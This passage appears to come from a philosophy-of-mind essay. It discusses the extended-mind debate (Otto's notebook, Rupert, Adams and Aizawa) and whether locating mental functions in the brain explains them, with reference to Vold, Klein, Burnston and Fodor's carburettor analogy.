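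Adams and Aizawa have a second argument that does apply to the notebook. They suggest that cognitive processes work on representations with *nonderived* content, meaning content that doesn't depend on earlier content. The words "53rd Street" mean what they do because English speakers already use them that way, whereas the content of Inga's brain states supposedly isn't derived from anything earlier. This requirement may be too strict, because a person who pictures a Venn diagram relies on a convention that other people invented, and it would be strange to deny that this is thinking. Adams and Aizawa offer their criterion as a hypothesis about what is distinctive of brains, so they could revise it to allow for such cases, but a looser criterion might also count the notebook as part of cognition.

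Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, asks what we would gain by accepting extended minds. He contrasts that view with *embedded cognition*, on which thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on the surroundings. Dennett had pointed out that some elderly people can look after themselves at home but not in an institution, because familiar objects remind them what to do. Moving them, Dennett wrote, means "literally separating them from large parts of their minds". Rupert thinks the reminders explain the difference, so we need not count them as parts of anyone's mind. If both views explain the facts equally well, he argues, we should prefer the one that changes less of what we already believe.

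He also rejects the argument that if we need to know about something to understand thinking, it must be part of thinking. Historians need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion.

Rupert gives a good reason not to use the extended view in explanations, but he does not prove it false. Whether the notebook carries Otto's belief depends on what we count as the system that uses it. The notebook is outside Otto but inside the larger system of Otto and notebook. Both descriptions predict that he will get lost if someone takes the notebook away. Adams and Aizawa worry that the debate could become a dispute about the word "cognitive", and it seems to come close to that when the question is where the vehicles are.

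### Functions that change places

Vold defends extended minds from a different starting point. She argues that mental functions are *multiply localisable*, meaning that the same function need not be in the same place. Language usually depends on the left half of the brain in right-handed people, but after an early injury it can develop in the right half. Experimenters have also rewired young ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to what would normally become the auditory cortex, and that area then processed some of what the animals saw.

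Vold distinguishes this claim, which is about where a function is located, from the better-known claim that different kinds of material can produce the same mental state. The rewired auditory cortex developed columns of cells like those in a normal visual cortex, so the same kind of structure may have formed in a new place. Kenneth Aizawa illustrates the difference with cars, which can have the engine in the front or the back regardless of how the engine is built. A philosopher who thinks that pain is just the firing of one type of nerve fibre could therefore accept that pain occurs in different places in different people.

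The evidence that functions can move mostly concerns which parts of the brain an animal or person needs, and it counts against any map meant to hold for everyone. The where-question can still have an answer for one person at one time. A patient's language may have moved from the left half of the brain to the right, but surgeons can still find out where it is now. Movement within the brain also doesn't show that a mental state can leave the brain. It only removes one reason for thinking that this is impossible, which is that each function belongs to one particular piece of tissue.

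### Locations as working hypotheses

In a 1993 book on how scientists explain complex systems, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described localisation as a research strategy. Scientists divide what a system does into simpler functions, a step called *decomposition*, and then look for the part responsible for each. They often begin by assigning a whole ability to a single part and then discover that the part is only one of several contributors. This happened with speech when Wernicke added a second area to the one Broca had identified. Bechtel and Richardson considered the first answer useful even though it was incomplete.

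The search can also change scientists' ideas about which functions there are to locate. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that monkeys have one visual pathway for identifying objects and another for locating them. Ten years later, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner revised this scheme, partly because of a brain-damaged patient known as D.F. She could not tell them how a slot was tilted, but she could turn a card to the correct angle and post it through. They proposed that the second pathway guides actions, including those that depend on an object's shape. Before this work, few people would have thought that reporting a tilt and acting on it relied on different visual functions.

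In *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, Viola discusses how far evidence about the brain should determine our list of mental functions. If each brain area has several functions and each function involves several areas, one response is to look for a list of functions that matches the areas more closely. Another is to accept that functions and areas don't match one to one.

Daniel Burnston favours something like the second response. In 2016 he argued that what a brain region does depends on the context, so a description of its function should specify that context. Cells in area MT, for example, respond to depth as well as to motion. In 2008 Syed Chowdhury and Gregory DeAngelis reported that inactivating MT badly impaired monkeys' ability to tell whether something was nearer or farther than a reference point. After the monkeys had trained on a finer depth task, inactivating MT no longer impaired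 the original one, although the cells' responses to depth had not changed. An observer could presumably have decoded depth from MT as well as before, but the monkeys no longer needed MT for the original task.

A critic could object that if a region's function changes with every task, naming the function will not help us predict anything new. Rathkopf's *Localization and Intrinsic Function* suggests another way to describe regions, by distinguishing functions that depend on a particular task from functions intrinsic to the tissue. A region might combine its inputs in the same way in every task, while other regions use the result for different purposes. The two kinds of description may be compatible. In the depth experiment, later areas seem to have changed which signals they relied on, and a description of MT alone would leave that out.

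In 2017, Colin Klein proposed a more modest interpretation of brain imaging. He argued that an experiment can provide evidence that a region is a *difference-maker*, meaning that a change in the region would change the mental process, rather than show which region performs a mental function. A difference-maker doesn't have to perform the process by itself, and it can influence the process in different ways. For example, a radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch determines only whether there is any sound, while the dial determines which station we hear.

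Klein's proposal is mainly about what a system needs and uses. A region that works like the switch is only needed, while one that works like the tuning dial comes closer to passing the test of use. But the music isn't in the dial, so being a difference-maker doesn't show that a region carries the content.

### Does it matter where the carburettor is?

Jerry Fodor granted in the London Review of Books in 1999 that brain scans might reveal where mental functions are, but he couldn't see why anyone should care. He did think it mattered *whether* functions have separate places. If the brain does different tasks in different places, it may well do them in different ways, which bears on old disputes about whether all thinking is of one basic kind. But he asked what more we learn from finding out where each function is once we know that functions are localised.

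Fodor's example was a car engine. To understand how the engine works, we have to know that the carburettor mixes air with the petrol. Fodor suggested that it makes no difference where the carburettor is unless we plan to remove it. He allowed a similar exception for surgeons. He also pointed out that if researchers never found a brain region specific to thinking about teapots, nobody would conclude that people don't think about teapots. Since brain imaging is expensive and takes money and students away from other research, he wanted a better reason for it than the hope that something might turn up.

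Fodor is right that coordinates explain very little. Learning that a region active during thoughts about teapots was two centimetres further back than expected would probably not help anyone understand those thoughts better. This doubt applies most clearly to studies that show only where an observer can decode a content.

But a part's place among the *other parts* can help explain what it does. A traditional carburettor can do its job because air and petrol reach it before they reach the cylinders. A mechanic who thought it came after the cylinders would misunderstand how the engine works. In the brain, too, researchers want to know which cells send signals to a region, which cells receive signals from it, and in what order they respond. Knowing where a region is also lets them stimulate or silence it, as in the experiments on MT.

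Fodor conceded that brain maps might improve our classification of mental processes if similar processes turned out to be near each other in the brain, but he saw no good reason to expect this. D.F.'s injury gave researchers a reason to revise their classification that didn't depend on such proximity. It impaired one use of vision and spared another, which suggested separating two abilities that they had been treating as one.
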